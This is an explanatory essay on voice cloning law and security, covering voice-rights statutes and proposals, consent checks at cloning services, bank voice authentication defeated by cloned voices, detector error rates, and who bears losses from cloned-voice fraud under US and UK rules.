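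Cloning makes this harder. Suppose the new actress lets a company clone her voice, and Sage's friends are sure the clone is Sage. If a court relied only on listeners, Sage would gain control over another woman's voice. If it considered only whose recordings the company had used, the company could use a soundalike, as Ford's agency did with Midler, and avoid paying Sage. A better rule would require Sage to show both that listeners recognise her in the clone and that the company either used her recordings or set out to imitate her.

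OpenAI faced this kind of dispute in May 2024, when it withdrew a voice called Sky from ChatGPT. Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down an offer to voice the product, said Sky sounded eerily like her. OpenAI said it had recorded another actress. Under the rule above, a court would examine how the company had chosen that actress and what it had told her to sound like.

An invented example shows why a company's records matter so much. Suppose people who know Sage's voice would recognise her in 80% of clones of her and mistake 1% of clones of other actresses for her. A company offers clones of 1,000 women, one of whom is Sage. If a friend picks out one voice as hers, the friend has only about a 7% chance of being right, because the other 999 voices would produce about ten false matches. If the company's files show that it made that voice from one of ten actresses, including Sage, the chance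 rises to about 90%. Records of uploads and payments could establish whose voice the company cloned without anyone listening.

The name a company gives a voice can also show whom it meant to imitate. Brittain (2024) reports the actors' allegation that Lovo offered celebrity sound-alikes called "Barack Yo Mama" and "Mark Zuckerpunch". It would be hard to argue that those resemblances were accidental, but a listener could not tell from the name "Sally Coleman" whom, if anyone, the voice was meant to imitate.

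### Voice rights in four legal systems

Newer laws and proposals protect everyone's voice, but they differ on other points.

| Law or proposal | Protection after death | Main exceptions | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | 10 years, and longer if commercial use continues | News, commentary, satire and parody, where the First Amendment protects them | Court orders, damages and the copier's profits |
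| The US NO FAKES bill | 10 years, renewable up to 70, in the 2025 version | Some uses that the First Amendment protects | Removal and damages |
| Denmark's draft of July 2025 | 50 years | Satire, parody and social criticism, unless they are seriously harmful misinformation | Removal and compensation |
| China's Civil Code | No fixed period, but close relatives can sue | News reporting, teaching, research and the public interest | Court orders, an apology and damages |

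The ELVIS Act defines a voice as a sound that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, whether it is the real voice or a simulation. The Act also covers people who distribute software whose main purpose is to produce voices or likenesses without permission. A general cloning program that customers can use lawfully may fall outside that provision.

The NO FAKES bill would create the first federal property right in a person's voice and likeness. The 2025 version covered only computer-generated replicas, so it would not have helped Midler, who was imitated by a human singer. According to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, the current bill would limit licences to 10 years, so an actor could not sign away a voice permanently. According to Piracy Monitor, the bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas.

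The bill is in its fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it with amendments on June 18, 2026. At that point, the bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House, and the House Judiciary Committee had not yet taken up the House version, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

Denmark's government proposed amending its Copyright Act to protect voices, and planned for the change to take effect on March 31, 2026. The draft forbids sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's voice or appearance with the public without consent. Unlike New York's law, it does not require a commercial purpose. Its protection lasts 50 years after death, which could matter in cases like that of Joyce Yost, a murdered woman whose testimony Utah prosecutors wanted to present in a cloned voice. She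 died in 1985, so a 50-year term would protect her voice until 2035, whereas a ten-year term would have ended in 1995.

The Beijing Internet Court decided the Chinese case closest to *Lehrman* in April 2024. A voice artist named Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company gave them to a software firm, which used them to make a text-to-speech voice for sale. The court ruled that owning the recordings did not give the company permission to clone her voice, and awarded her 250,000 yuan, then about $35,000. It asked whether the public, or people in the relevant field, could connect the synthetic voice with her by its tone and manner of speaking. That test would help Lehrman and Sage, whose colleagues stated in writing that they recognised the clones.

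Contract law can also limit how much permission a performer gives. Since January 2025, New York and California have refused to enforce contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the terms don't reasonably describe the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. These laws would help an actor in Lehrman's position if a client later relied on a broad phrase such as "any purpose".

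### Free-speech objections to voice rights

A law that lets people control every imitation of their voice would also let politicians suppress satire. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) says the NO FAKES bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real harms to privacy. Three Republican senators also raised First Amendment concerns when the committee voted, although none opposed the bill, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

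One reply is that the bill exempts some replicas that the First Amendment protects. The sponsors also argue, in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), that scammers and online predators should not have "a free pass" to exploit people's voices. The Supreme Court has also accepted that performers' rights can limit speech. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), it held that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent.

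These replies work better for a company that sells a clone of someone's voice than for a website that hosts other people's recordings. The website often cannot tell whether the speaker consented or whether a court would consider the clip a parody. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts a platform's possible liability at up to $750,000 per work. If a platform thinks a complaint about a clip has a 1% chance of being justified, and leaving the clip up risks the full penalty, its expected loss is $7,500. That is far more than it is likely to earn from the clip, while deleting the clip would cost it almost nothing, even if the clip is a lawful parody.

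Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, makes the same point when she calls the penalties a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material. This is the most convincing objection to the bill. Congress could reduce the problem by lowering the penalties for platforms that make honest mistakes and by penalising people who send false complaints. New York's law causes fewer problems because it covers only advertising and trade, and courts do not apply it to news or matters of public interest. But it does less for someone whose cloned voice spreads online without anyone selling anything.

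### How cloning services check consent

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six voice-cloning products. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, relied on the customer's word, typically a ticked box confirming a legal right to clone the voice. Descript required the speaker to read out a consent statement. Resemble AI required a customer's first clone to come from speech recorded on the spot. The results may be out of date, since Lovo has gone bankrupt and Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in 2025.

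When a customer ticks a box to confirm they have permission to copy a voice, the service can blame them if they lied. The box doesn't stop them from lying, and the person whose voice they copied may never find out.

A spoken statement of consent is better, but a customer can fake it with another company's product, just as he could fake the random sentence in Saygili and colleagues' voice check. He could clone the voice of the contractor's client from her voicemail greeting and use it to say "I consent to the cloning of my voice". The service would then match this recording to the sample he had uploaded.

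Even a consent statement recorded by the real speaker may not show that the speaker agreed to be cloned. Voice actors read other people's scripts, so the Fiverr customers could have included a consent statement in the lines they paid Lehrman and Sage to record. Software would have correctly confirmed that the actors spoke the words, although neither had agreed to be cloned. A service could prevent this by contacting the speaker directly, for example through an agent or an address it found independently, and explaining how customers would use the clone. That would be expensive for a service that charges a few dollars a month, but reasonable for one that plans to sell a person's voice to thousands of subscribers.

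### Who is speaking through an authorised clone

Consent to make a clone also doesn't settle who may use it later. An actor may agree to a clone for her own use, and a stranger may then get into her account and speak through it. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, a paper from the US National Security Agency, Gerstner (2026) tries to identify who is speaking through a voice already known to be synthetic.

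The method applies to voice conversion, in which one person, whom Gerstner calls the driver, speaks and software changes the sound to another person's voice. The output keeps the driver's words and some of the driver's manner of speaking, such as rhythm. The method has to identify the driver from that manner of speaking, regardless of whose voice the recording sounds like.

To test this, Gerstner took speech from video calls by 46 people and used each person's speech to drive a clone of their own voice and clones of the other 45. This produced nearly 5 hours of people speaking through their own clones and about 90 hours through someone else's.

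She began with TitaNet, an existing speaker-verification program trained only on human speech. It was good at the easier task of telling genuine recordings of a known person from clones. Given about two minutes of the person's real speech for comparison, it scored a randomly chosen genuine recording as a closer match than a randomly chosen clone about 98% of the time. The figure was 91% on the recordings of politicians and celebrities that Müller, Czempin and colleagues had collected from the internet.

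Those results are better than one might expect, given that clones from a newer program, described in the first section, scored higher than genuine recordings on a similar measure. TitaNet might do worse on clones made today, because Gerstner made hers with a method published in 2023 and the internet collection is even older.

TitaNet failed at the main task. When Gerstner gave it samples of people using their own clones, it correctly accepted them, but it also accepted strangers who spoke through the same clones. It was still recognising the sound of the voice, which a thief would have copied.

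Gerstner then retrained TitaNet on 40 of the people to group recordings by driver, regardless of how they sounded. She tested it on the other six, who did not appear in the training data as drivers or as clones. It separated authorised from unauthorised drivers better than before, but she reports the improvement only as curves for each person and gives no overall error rate. Six people are also too few to show how often it would reject an actor or accept a stranger, and Gerstner notes that a person's speaking style can change with mood or surroundings.

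Even a reliable version would identify the driver but not show whether that person had permission to use the clone. An actor might license her clone to a studio and let other performers drive it. If the contractor's client types "go ahead with the work" into a text-to-speech clone of herself, there is no driver's speech to analyse. The contractor would need other evidence that the client sent the message, such as a record of who had logged in to her account.

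## Spoken consent and voice checks at banks

Some banks and government agencies let callers prove who they are by speaking a set phrase, which software compares with a stored sample. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice* describes how, in 2023, a reporter used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at the British bank Lloyds. The system rejected several attempts before it accepted one, and he also had to give his date of birth. He could then see his balance and recent payments.

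The same year, a Guardian Australia reporter passed the voice check at Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, with a clone made from four minutes of speech, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. A BBC reporter later used a cloned voice to pass the checks at two more British banks, Santander and Halifax (Vahl, *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*). Because she called from her registered number, she thought a thief would also have needed her unlocked phone.

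None of the three described moving any money, but account details help with other frauds. Vahl mentions a woman who believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

Lloyds replied in 2023 that it had seen no fraud of this kind against its customers and that its Voice ID was safer than security questions. Santander and Halifax later said much the same. They may be right about the questions, since criminals can often buy or look up the answers. The lack of known fraud is less reassuring, because when a clone fools the software, the call is recorded as a successful check.

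This changed little for customers. In November 2026, Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page still offered the service and told customers that "only you will be able to access your bank account information" by voice. The 2023 test contradicts that claim. Centrelink also still offers voiceprints. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated November 9, 2026, states that the system can detect impostors and recordings but gives no error rates. The Australian Taxation Office still used voiceprints in January 2026, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026).

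Some of the companies that sold such checks are leaving the market. Amazon set May 20, 2026 as the end date for its call-centre service, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. Mitchell (2025) reports in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* that Google removed its product from its website in 2025. Microsoft owns Nuance, which supplied Centrelink's check and once had 80–90% of the market. A consultant told Mitchell he was 95% sure that Nuance's product would be gone or very different within five years. He blamed low sales and poor fit with the companies' other business, as well as cloning.

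### Enrolment, comparison and threshold

A voice check, a form of speaker verification, begins with enrolment. At Centrelink, a caller enters a customer number and says "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. Callers without a temporary PIN then wait for an employee to confirm who they are. Without this step, a stranger could enrol in the customer's name and pass every later check in his own voice.

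The software stores a representation of the customer's voice speaking a phrase. When someone calls later and repeats the phrase, the software compares the new recording with the stored representation and accepts the caller if the similarity score is above a threshold.

With a higher threshold, a bank accepts fewer impostors but rejects more real customers. NIST, the US standards institute, requires biometric checks on federal online services to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, and recommends that they reject fewer than 5% of genuine users.

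A voice check that wrongly rejects only 5% of genuine callers can still turn away far more customers than fraudsters. ABA Banking Journal (2026) cites an estimate that about one in 750 banking calls was potentially fraudulent. At that rate, 100 of 75,000 callers would be suspect and 74,900 genuine. A check that caught all 100 but rejected 5% of the others would turn away 3,745 customers, so about 97% of the people it rejected would be genuine. Banks therefore need another way to identify people who fail, and staff who use the check all day may come to treat a failure as routine.

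NIST's limit of one in 10,000 applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who do not try to imitate anyone. That limit is no longer very useful for voices now that they can be cloned, and the same guideline states that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used". The guideline does not bind private banks.

### Error rates with and without a detector

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a speaker-verification system to accept only 0.01% of human impostors, then tested it with cloned voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. The system accepted 43% of the clones from one program, 56% from another and 83% from a third.

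A threshold high enough to stop most of the clones would also have stopped many customers. The clones' average similarity scores were between 0.56 and 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers built the system themselves from a common design and gave each cloning program 20 minutes of speech, so clones could pass a particular bank's check more or less often.

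Adding a deepfake detector helps most if it was trained on clones from the program being used. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three programs in its training data, but 24.84% on a small set of recordings that included speech from eight other systems. If a bank used both checks and their errors were independent, a clone with an 83% chance of passing the voice check would have a 0.7% chance of passing both when the detector had been trained on its program, and about a 21% chance when it had not. At the higher error rate, the detector would also flag about a quarter of genuine callers.

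Other recent detectors do better. One company's own report lists four commercial rivals with equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on the ASVspoof 5 competition recordings (*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, 2026). But those recordings are two years old, and criminals can use newer voice-cloning programs.

The result of a voice check also depends on how the bank combines the voice-match score with the clone-detector score. Suppose the first score means the voice is 10,000 times as probable if the caller is the customer as if she is another person, but the second means it is ten times as probable if it is a clone as if it is the customer's own. Averaging the two results on a logarithmic scale gives a likelihood ratio of about 32 in the caller's favour, because the strong match outweighs the warning. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*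 (2025) recommends a formula that compares the possibility that the caller is the customer with both alternatives together. If a clone and a human impostor are equally likely beforehand, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.2, which counts against the caller.

In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) tested a combined system on human impostors and cloned voices together. Its equal error rate was 3.24% on one collection and 5.23% on the ASVspoof 5 recordings. These figures depend on the mix of impostors and clones in the test, so a bank whose attackers all used clones could see a different rate.

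Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026), in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, tested how well systems could distinguish between the customer, another person and a synthetic voice. Three conventional combinations of a speaker check and a synthetic-voice detector were right 80–87% of the time, and a specially trained audio language model was right 89% of the time. Each system had one sample of the customer's voice, whereas Lloyds requires at least three.

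### What a recorded "yes" proves

In a bank's voice check, software checks the speaker's voice before the bank acts. Companies may also record a customer's spoken consent to buy insurance, pay a bill or change telephone companies. The company usually keeps this recording and relies on it only if the customer later objects.

In US law, a recorded "yes" can be a signature. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 defines an electronic signature to include an "electronic sound" that a person adopted with the intent to sign. Nearly every state has also enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an electronic signature belongs to a person only if it was that person's act. Even an exact clone of a customer's voice is not her act if a stranger made and used it.

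If a seller sues for the price and the customer denies speaking, the seller must persuade the jury that she is more likely than not the person who agreed, even after the court has admitted the recording. If the jurors think the voice is equally likely to be the customer's or a clone, the seller loses.

Some rules also specify what the recording must contain. Under the Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule, a telemarketer who relies on recorded consent to take money from a bank account must record the customer's authorisation along with details such as the amount, the payment date and the customer's name. This protects a customer who said "yes" to a different question, but it does little against an impostor, who can use a cloned voice to agree to every detail.

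Under federal rules on switching telephone companies, a company can have an independent firm record the customer's consent, or it can have the customer confirm electronically by calling from the line she wants to switch. The call is a better safeguard because it gives evidence of who controls the line, which a recording of her voice does not. A seller can get similar evidence by phoning the number the customer has used for years and keeping the call records.

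### A $20,000 transfer ordered by a clone

Suppose a fraudster clones the voice of the contractor's client from the video on her firm's website. He phones her bank, uses the clone to impersonate her and sends $20,000 to an account he controls. She reports the fraud the next day.

If the money came from her personal account, she could try to rely on the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Where the Act applies, the bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer. If it cannot, she loses at most $50, provided she reports promptly. The limit rises to $500 if she waits more than two business days after learning that her means of access was lost or stolen, and she can lose more if she ignores her statement for over 60 days. Carelessness with her voice does not raise the limits.

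The Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes transfers that a consumer arranges with her bank by phone, unless the bank has a written plan for such transfers. A brochure describing the service can count as a written plan. In *Kashanchi v. Texas Commerce Medical Bank* (1983), someone other than the customers phoned the bank and moved $4,900 out of their account. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the transfer. The Act also generally excludes wire transfers.

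Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, would govern a wire from the firm's account, and usually one from her personal account too. The bank bears the loss by default because the client did not authorise the payment. It can shift the loss to her if they had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith.

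A bank employee's belief that he recognised a customer's voice would probably not count as a security procedure under Article 4A. Comparing a signature with a specimen does not count by itself, and recognising a voice is similar. In a 2020 fraud that Xavier describes, a bank manager sent $35 million because a caller sounded like a company director. The manager's recognition of the voice alone should not have made the company bear the loss under Article 4A.

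Voice-matching software is a harder case. Amendments from 2022, which many states have adopted, add "sounds" and "biometrics" to the things a security procedure may use. Under these amendments, requiring an order to come from a known telephone number does not by itself qualify as a security procedure. A procedure that qualifies must still be commercially reasonable.

A judge decides whether a bank's security procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of her payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The bank could point out that large banks elsewhere still use voice checks. The customer could answer that those banks combine them with other checks, that NIST rejects voice comparison, and that cloned voices often pass. If her firm normally sends $2,000 to the same few suppliers, using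 only a voice check to approve a $20,000 payment to a stranger should fail the test in 2026.

A customer who loses money to fraud would have a weaker claim against the bank if she had turned down a safer way to approve payments. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a company lost $440,000 after declining a system that required two people to approve each payment. A federal appeals court made the company bear the loss.

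| Account and check | Who bears the $20,000 |
|---|---|
| Personal account, transfer covered by the 1978 Act | The bank, apart from at most $50 |
| Firm's account, employee recognised the voice | Probably the bank |
| Firm's account, agreed voice check that was not commercially reasonable | The bank |
| Firm's account, agreed and reasonable procedure that the bank followed | The firm, with one exception |

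The exception applies if the firm proves that the fraudster was not someone it had trusted with its payments, and that he did not get access, or information that helped him, from a source the firm controlled. Lawmakers had passwords and codes in mind. But this fraudster got the voice from the firm's own website, so the bank could argue that the exception does not apply, even though the firm was not careless. The firm could reply that a public video is not the kind of information the rule covers. The firm's reading is better, because under the bank's reading almost any business whose owner speaks in public would lose the exception, but the wording does not rule out the bank's argument.

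### Refunds in the United Kingdom

If a client had not authorised a payment, a British bank would have to refund her by the end of the next business day under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, unless it had grounds to suspect her of fraud. If she denies authorising the payment, a record that the caller passed the voice check does not necessarily prove that she did. She might have to bear £35 of the loss, or all of it if she had been grossly negligent. The smallest businesses get the same protection, while larger ones can agree to different terms.

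The US and Britain differ more when a cloned voice deceives the customer rather than the bank. If a customer hears what sounds like her son asking for money and sends it herself, US law treats the payment as authorised, and her bank normally owes her nothing. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities for many such payments, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The bank can deduct up to £100, except from vulnerable customers, and can refuse someone who was grossly negligent. The rule does not cover payments abroad.

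Neither British rule requires the customer to prove that the voice was a clone. The customer would have the same claim if a talented mimic had made the call. The banks pay even when they could not have detected the fraud, and they presumably pass some of the cost on to all their customers. But they can do more than any single customer to spot a suspicious payment.

### Checks that do not rely on the voice

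A bank can call the customer back at a number it already has on file. This stops a fraudster who has only a clone of her voice, because the call goes to her phone. It fails if he has stolen the phone, redirected her calls or already persuaded the bank to change the number.

The main cost of a call-back is the employee's time. If the call takes four minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $2. To recover that cost, call-backs would have to stop one fraud in every 10,000 transfers of $20,000, or one in every 100 transfers of $200. They therefore make sense for large or unusual payments. PCBB (2026), a bank that serves other banks, also warns that extra checks frustrate legitimate customers.

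Xavier recommends confirming any sensitive request through a second channel. A bank might text the customer a code or ask them to approve the payment in an app. Codes are cheap to send, but a caller pretending to be the bank can talk a customer into reading one out. If a thief is already using the phone that receives the code, the second channel adds no protection.

Device keys are a stronger check. The bank sends a new random number to the customer's phone or a small security key, and the device signs it with a secret key it stores. A cloned voice cannot produce this signature, and a well-designed system also refuses to sign for a fake website. The software costs little per payment, but separate security keys cost money to buy and replace. The bank also needs a safe way to help customers who lose their devices. If it restores access to any caller who sounds like the customer, a fraudster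 can clone the customer's voice and claim to have lost the device.

These replacements exclude people whom a voice check may serve well. Centrelink callers with a voiceprint do not have to remember a PIN, which helps people with a poor memory or no smartphone. In New Zealand, an older woman failed her bank's security questions by telephone and lost access to online banking. The banking ombudsman found that the bank had breached no duty (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer*, 2026). In an earlier complaint, about a bank that moved its security checks to an app, the ombudsman found no discrimination against older customers because the change applied to everyone (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, *Bank's authentication change did not discriminate against older customers*, 2025); such a change is still harder on customers who have only a landline.

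Voice checks also exclude some customers. Lloyds advises customers who use a speech synthesiser not to enrol, because other people's machines may have the same voice. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN 6253088*, a British customer could not use Halifax's voice check, and the ombudsman did not think the bank had to tell him why.

NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for every user. A bank that drops voice checks needs another way to verify customers without apps, such as a call-back to a landline, a security key with large buttons or spoken prompts, or an appointment at a branch. The call-back may be the only option that works for a customer who cannot easily travel, and the bank could lower the risk by limiting how much that customer can send to a new recipient by phone.
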